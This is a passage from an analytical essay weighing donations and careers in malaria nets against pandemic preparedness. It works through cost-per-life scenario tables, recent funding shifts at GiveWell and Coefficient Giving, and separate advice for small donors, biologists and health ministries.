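Other funders can reduce what a gift to either cause achieves. If half of a preparedness gift replaces money that a larger funder would have given, the gift achieves half as much. With nets, other funders may already have paid for the best campaigns. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, puts the value of the Congo net grant at roughly 16 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell now funds programmes as low as six times the benchmark. If the Congo nets avert a death for $4,100, a grant at six times the benchmark averts one for about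 $11,000. The table therefore uses $5,000 per life for nets where good campaigns still lack money, and $10,000 where they are already funded.

The last two columns show the better option and how many times as much good it does.

| Estimated cost per life, preparedness | Share of estimate believed | Multiplier for future people | Others would replace half the preparedness gift | Others have funded the best net campaigns |
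|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | All | 1 | Nets, 8 | Nets, 2 |
| $20,000 | All | 10 | Preparedness, 1.25 | Preparedness, 5 |
| $20,000 | A tenth | 1 | Nets, 80 | Nets, 20 |
| $20,000 | A tenth | 10 | Nets, 8 | Nets, 2 |
| $1,000 | All | 1 | Preparedness, 2.5 | Preparedness, 10 |
| $1,000 | All | 10 | Preparedness, 25 | Preparedness, 100 |
| $1,000 | A tenth | 1 | Nets, 4 | Equal |
| $1,000 | A tenth | 10 | Preparedness, 2.5 | Preparedness, 10 |

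In the seventh row, $1 million would save 1,000 people at $1,000 per life. The sceptical donor expects a tenth of that, or 100 people. If half her gift replaces someone else's, she would save 50, whereas $1 million of nets at $5,000 per life would save 200. If her gift replaces no one else's, but other funders have already paid for the best net campaigns, both options would save 100.

Nets are the better choice in seven of the 16 cases and preparedness in eight, but this count means little because the cases are not equally likely. A donor who gives no extra weight to future people should choose preparedness only if she has found a project far cheaper than the broad programmes and trusts most of the estimate. If she uses a multiplier of ten to account for future people, she should choose preparedness unless the project is ordinary and she is sceptical of the estimate. With a multiplier of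 100, she should choose preparedness whatever the other three inputs are.

### What the large funders are doing

The fourth input has changed most since 2025. GiveWell made 131 grants worth $418 million in its 2025 grant year. Of these, 25 grants worth about $53 million went directly to urgent gaps left by the US aid cuts. GiveWell's *February 2026 Updates* (2026) gives the example of $1.9 million for 16 health facilities in northern Cameroon that were at risk of losing critical services after USAID suddenly cancelled their funding.

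Some of the help came as guarantees. In parts of Africa, health workers give young children preventive malaria drugs during the rainy season, and they have to plan these campaigns months ahead. GiveWell paid for preparations in six countries where US money was in doubt. The US money came back in time in five of them, so GiveWell had to help pay for the campaign itself in only one. GiveWell thinks some of the campaigns might not have happened without this backing.

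GiveWell also raised more money than it had expected. It sets its threshold so that it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above it. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it lowered the threshold from eight to six times its benchmark early in 2026, which might allow about $90 million of extra grants that year. If the aid cuts had opened up excellent opportunities faster than GiveWell's income grew, the threshold should have risen. But GiveWell can only fund gaps its researchers have had time to investigate, so the lower threshold doesn't show that donors have made up for the cuts.

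Much of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving. In December 2025 it set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and in July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the funder expects much more philanthropic money in future, which will take the best opportunities, so a dollar does more good now than it will later. Coefficient Giving also halved the cost-effectiveness it requires of global health grants, which now qualify if they save at least one year of healthy life per $100.

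Biosecurity has its own budget and team. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports biosecurity grants of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. The money is mainly for reducing catastrophic risks from new technology. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists affordable respirators, sequencing, germicidal light and DNA order screening among its grantees' work.

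Coefficient tries to make its last global health dollar do as much good as GiveWell's last dollar, but it does not apply the same standard to biosecurity. A donor therefore can't infer which field needs her money more from the fact that GiveWell gets over six times as much as biosecurity. The fivefold growth in biosecurity grants also doesn't show that the field is now crowded. 80,000 Hours estimates that total spending on preventing engineered pandemics is $1 billion to $2 billion a year. If that is right, Coefficient's extra $85 million in 2026 raised the total by only 4% to 9%.

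### Giving $5,000 a year

At $5,000 to $10,000 per life saved, someone who gives $5,000 a year to malaria nets can expect to save a life every year or two, or 15 to 30 lives over 30 years.

GiveWell's growth has not changed much for donors who give thousands. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, a forum post, advises them to carry on as they are. It advises donors who give millions to rethink, and to consider helping to build other organisations that can use the money expected next year. The post's author works with a global health fund and declares a conflict of interest.

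She still has to choose between GiveWell's funds. The Top Charities Fund supports only the four programmes GiveWell is most confident in, while the All Grants Fund can also pay for pilots and research. GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) recommends the All Grants Fund this year, because flexibility matters more as its grants grow.

The two funds may differ less than they seem to. About $58 million of the Congo net grant came from the Top Charities Fund. Lewars points out that such donations free GiveWell and Coefficient to spend their flexible money on other grants, probably nearer the threshold. A donor who thinks she has bought nets may therefore have paid for a grant that does a little over a third as much good. He considers even that grant an extremely competitive use of money.

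Preparedness is harder to fund with small donations. A laboratory can't do much with $5,000, and the donor can't easily judge its work. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give a share of their income, advises donors to use funds run by specialists, particularly for catastrophic risks, where impact is harder to measure. It recommends Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, and its own Risks and Resilience Fund mostly passes money to specialist funds like that one.

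These funds cover more than pandemics. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* also supports work on the risks from nuclear weapons, war between great powers and AI, and looks for projects that other grantmakers neglect. The three grants it lists for October 2026, worth $250,000 in total, concern nuclear risks and conflict in space. If a fifth of such a fund goes to biosecurity, only $1,000 of her $5,000 will be spent on biosecurity.

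She could instead give directly to a specialist group. Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* recommends SecureBio and IBBIS. IBBIS develops practical tools to make biotechnology safer, and Founders Pledge helped to launch it with $3 million. But a large funder may give such a group less if small donors give it more. Coefficient says it will keep turning down good proposals, so some worthwhile projects will lack money, but she would need to know why it had refused them.

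Small donors can pool their money in a donor lottery. For example, twenty people each put in $5,000, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole $100,000 goes. Each still directs $5,000 on average, but the winner has enough money to justify a few weeks of research and to fund a small project alone.

A donor without special knowledge or a strong concern for future people should probably give to GiveWell. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has given the largest share of his own donations to GiveWell and its recommendations. In *Suggestions for Individual Donors from Coefficient Giving*, he says GiveWell suits individuals partly because it publishes detailed explanations. A donor who cares strongly about future people should prefer one of the catastrophic risk funds, though she will have to trust its managers.

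### A biologist choosing a career

More funding can't quickly produce more trained biologists. Coefficient's biosecurity and AI staff write that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them." If so, a capable biologist may be worth much more to the field than her salary. But Coefficient is a funder trying to recruit, and its claim covers AI safety as well as biosecurity. Even if the field is short of people, a particular laboratory might have 100 good applicants for one job.

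She could compare direct work with earning money to donate. Suppose she could earn $150,000 a year at a drug company and give $30,000 of it to nets, which would save six people a year at $5,000 each. If pandemics kill an average of 1.6 million people a year, direct work would match this if she prevented one in every 270,000 of those deaths, beyond what the next-best candidate for her job would have prevented. Nobody could tell whether she had done so, even though the target sounds easy to meet.

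A person's *comparative advantage* also matters, meaning the job in which they most outperform the other candidates. Suppose preparedness and malaria research each have one vacancy. Over a career, a virologist would save 1,000 people in preparedness or 900 in malaria, and a statistician would save 200 or 800. The virologist is better at both jobs, but together they save more people if she takes the preparedness job and the statistician takes the malaria one (1,800) than the other way round (1,100). If each had the other's numbers, the virologist should work on malaria, even if preparedness were the more neglected field.

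80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* ranks catastrophic pandemics third, after two risks from AI, and global health second from last in its main list. But the charity says personal fit can easily outweigh the ranking. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) stresses that even problems near the bottom are hugely more pressing than most of what people work on.

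The ranking depends on views that the biologist may not share. 80,000 Hours gives great weight to catastrophic risks, future generations and the arrival of very powerful AI, and it is fairly open to work that may achieve nothing. It accepts that global health might rank first for someone who rejected all these views and gave no moral weight to animals. Since April 2025 it has focused on AI and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems, so its low ranking of global health rests mainly on older research.

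A young biologist can delay choosing between global health and pandemic preparedness. She could train in sequencing, immunology or vaccine design, which are useful against both malaria and new viruses, and try short projects in each field. In 2026, for example, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* invited expressions of interest of no more than 500 words. She should also choose supervisors who take safety seriously, because a careless experiment or publication on dangerous viruses could help cause a pandemic, which is a worse result than the money wasted by a poor bed-net campaign.

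### A health ministry in a malarial country

Rich governments can pay for things that no donor could. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). At that rate, Coefficient would need 30 years to fund the $60 billion of vaccine factories that Glennerster and colleagues propose.

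A ministry in a poor malarial country has far less money, and it has a duty to its own citizens. Suppose $5 million a year could fund either a sequencing laboratory that would save 300 people at home and 3,000 abroad, or nets that would save 1,000 people at home. The ministry should prefer the nets, even though the laboratory would save more people in total. But saving 300 citizens with nets would cost $1.5 million, so the ministry could reasonably pay up to that much towards the laboratory if foreign donors covered the rest.

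Countries that receive international grants for preparedness are also expected to contribute their own money. In February 2026 the Pandemic Fund (2026) awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects, alongside $1.56 billion from participating countries' budgets. That averages $25 million in grants and $78 million in domestic money per project. Before applying, a ministry should work out whether its share is money it already spends on laboratories and health workers, or money it would have to take from malaria treatment.

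The ministry may be able to save many lives from malaria by keeping net campaigns on time. According to GiveWell, earlier campaigns in Congo ran late because the government did not have all the money it needed to plan a full cycle in advance. Suppose a province has a million children under five, malaria would kill 0.88% of them a year without nets, and nets halve that risk. If a campaign is six months late, and 30% of the children sleep under old nets in the meantime when 80% could have had new ones, about 1,100 more children would die. A small reserve to cover late payments could be a better use of money than more nets or a new laboratory.

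The ministry can't count on the Global Fund, the largest donor, to fill every gap. No country can get more than 10% of the Fund's malaria money, although Congo alone has about 11% of malaria deaths. The Center for Global Development's *It's Time for Health Aid to Refocus on the Poorest Countries* also reports that these countries' share of health aid has fallen from nearly 70% in the early 2000s to less than 40%. Their ministers have a good case for asking for more of the existing aid, whichever disease it is for.

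She should therefore usually pay for malaria control and the basic services that detect any outbreak, and ask others to pay for equipment that mainly protects the rest of the world.

### Whether to divide the money

Dividing resources makes sense for a funder large enough to use up the best opportunities. Suppose returns are logarithmic, a funder supplies all the money in two fields, and equal percentage increases do three times as much good in preparedness as in malaria. The funder should then give three-quarters of its money to preparedness and a quarter to malaria, because at that split the next dollar does equal good in both. Giving everything to preparedness would leave very cheap ways of saving lives from malaria unfunded.

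A small donor, by contrast, should give to only one cause, as the economist Steven Landsburg argued in *Slate* in 1997. Her $5,000 adds about 0.0001% to the $3.9 billion that the world spends on malaria. If malaria was 10% better than preparedness before her gift, it is still 10% better afterwards, so her second $2,500 should go to the same cause as her first. Splitting the money, as an investor would to limit losses, mostly protects her from the thought of having achieved nothing, and the people she could have helped get less on average.

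However, GiveWell has more than 30,000 donors. If each of them moved $5,000 to biosecurity on the same advice, the total would be $150 million, as much as Coefficient has given to that field so far this year. Advisers to large groups therefore have reason to spread people across several options, and 80,000 Hours does not want all its readers to work on its top one or two problems. An individual can still choose one option, provided she notices when many others have chosen it too.

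Moral uncertainty is another reason to split donations. Suppose a donor with $5,000 thinks there is a 20% chance that future people matter so much that preparedness does 50 times as much good as nets, and an 80% chance that it does a quarter as much. On average, preparedness does about ten times as much good, so she would give it everything because of a moral view she thinks is probably wrong. If she instead gave each view a share of the budget equal to its probability, $1,000 would go to preparedness and $4,000 to nets. This stops the view with the largest numbers from always determining the whole budget, but it ignores how much is at stake. Philosophers have no agreed way to compare the two views.

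Karnofsky proposed a version of this for Open Philanthropy in 2016 and called it *worldview diversification*. A worldview is a set of values and hard-to-test beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping people who are alive now or protecting future generations. He thought a large funder should put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, because returns would diminish if it backed only one. He also argued that people with different worldviews might have agreed to share the money before knowing which of them would control it.

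Coefficient's leaders still disagree about whether diversification is a reason to fund GiveWell's grants beyond their returns. Berger thinks these safer, better-tested grants have modest value as worldview diversification alongside Coefficient's riskier ones. Otis Reid, who wrote the July announcement with him, thinks that comparing returns already captures this benefit.

The case for splitting a donation between the two causes is much weaker for someone giving $5,000, because large funders already support both fields. But she might reasonably give $500 to a second cause if that keeps her learning about it, or if she would otherwise stop giving. She gives up little good if the two causes are about equally effective. If one does eight times as much good per dollar, moving a tenth of her gift to the other reduces the good she does by about 9%.

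### How often to revise the choice

Funders changed their plans several times within a year:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | GiveWell sets its threshold at 8 times its benchmark |
| December 2025 | Coefficient Giving allocates $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 |
| March 2026 | GiveWell plans to grant at least $500 million in 2026 |
| July 2026 | Coefficient raises its allocation to $1 billion; GiveWell has by now lowered its threshold to 6 times |
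| August 2026 | GiveWell announces $276 million for nets in Congo |
| Autumn 2026 | GiveWell expects to grant over $1 billion in 2026, and at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 to 2032 |

In July, Coefficient called its $1 billion a one-off surge. Later that year, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid announced a further commitment averaging $1.75 billion a year. A donor who had expected Coefficient's support for GiveWell to fall back after 2026 would have had to revise that forecast.

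The money also might not arrive. Coefficient says its plans depend on the value of some extremely volatile assets. Smith cites an estimate that share sales by two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean almost $40 billion a year, nearly as much as all health aid in 2025. Berger told him that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much of the money it would receive.

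Most of these changes are too small to reverse a considered choice. When GiveWell lowered its threshold from eight to six, the value of its marginal grant fell by a quarter. A donor who thought nets were four times as good as her best preparedness option should still think they are about three times as good. She needs to reconsider only if the two were already close, or if several changes favor the same option.

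For most donors, a yearly review before giving is enough. Lewars suggests watching whether GiveWell spends money as fast as it receives it, whether its threshold moves again, and whether other donors make very large gifts. He thinks there is already a reasonable case for moving some money from global health to other causes, though he runs a fund and an advisory business that could gain if donors look beyond GiveWell. GiveWell has promised to tell donors if it receives so much funding that it thinks they have more effective options. For preparedness, donors should look for new government budgets and trial results, and remember that money is usually scarcest in years without a major outbreak.

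Expected future funding also affects when to give. Coefficient is spending faster because it thinks later donors will take the best opportunities. Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund, by contrast, invests donations and may hold them for decades until they can do the most good for future generations. Coefficient's reasoning is stronger for malaria, since nets are available now and children are dying for lack of them. Waiting makes more sense for a preparedness donor who can't yet find a good project, but if everyone waits, there will be no trained staff to use the money later.

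A biologist should change course less often than a donor, because retraining can take years. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd describes how 80,000 Hours moved its attention from global health to pandemics and then to AI. A biologist who retrained each time would have spent much of that period as a student. She would do better to review her choice at natural breaks, such as the end of a degree or contract, and to move only if the new work looks several times better even after accounting for the years lost to retraining.

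A health ministry has to plan around bed net campaigns that come every 30 to 36 months and grants that usually last three years. It should hold its main review early enough to order the next round of nets. It also needs a plan for losing a donor mid-cycle, listing the services it would protect first and how many months it could pay for them.
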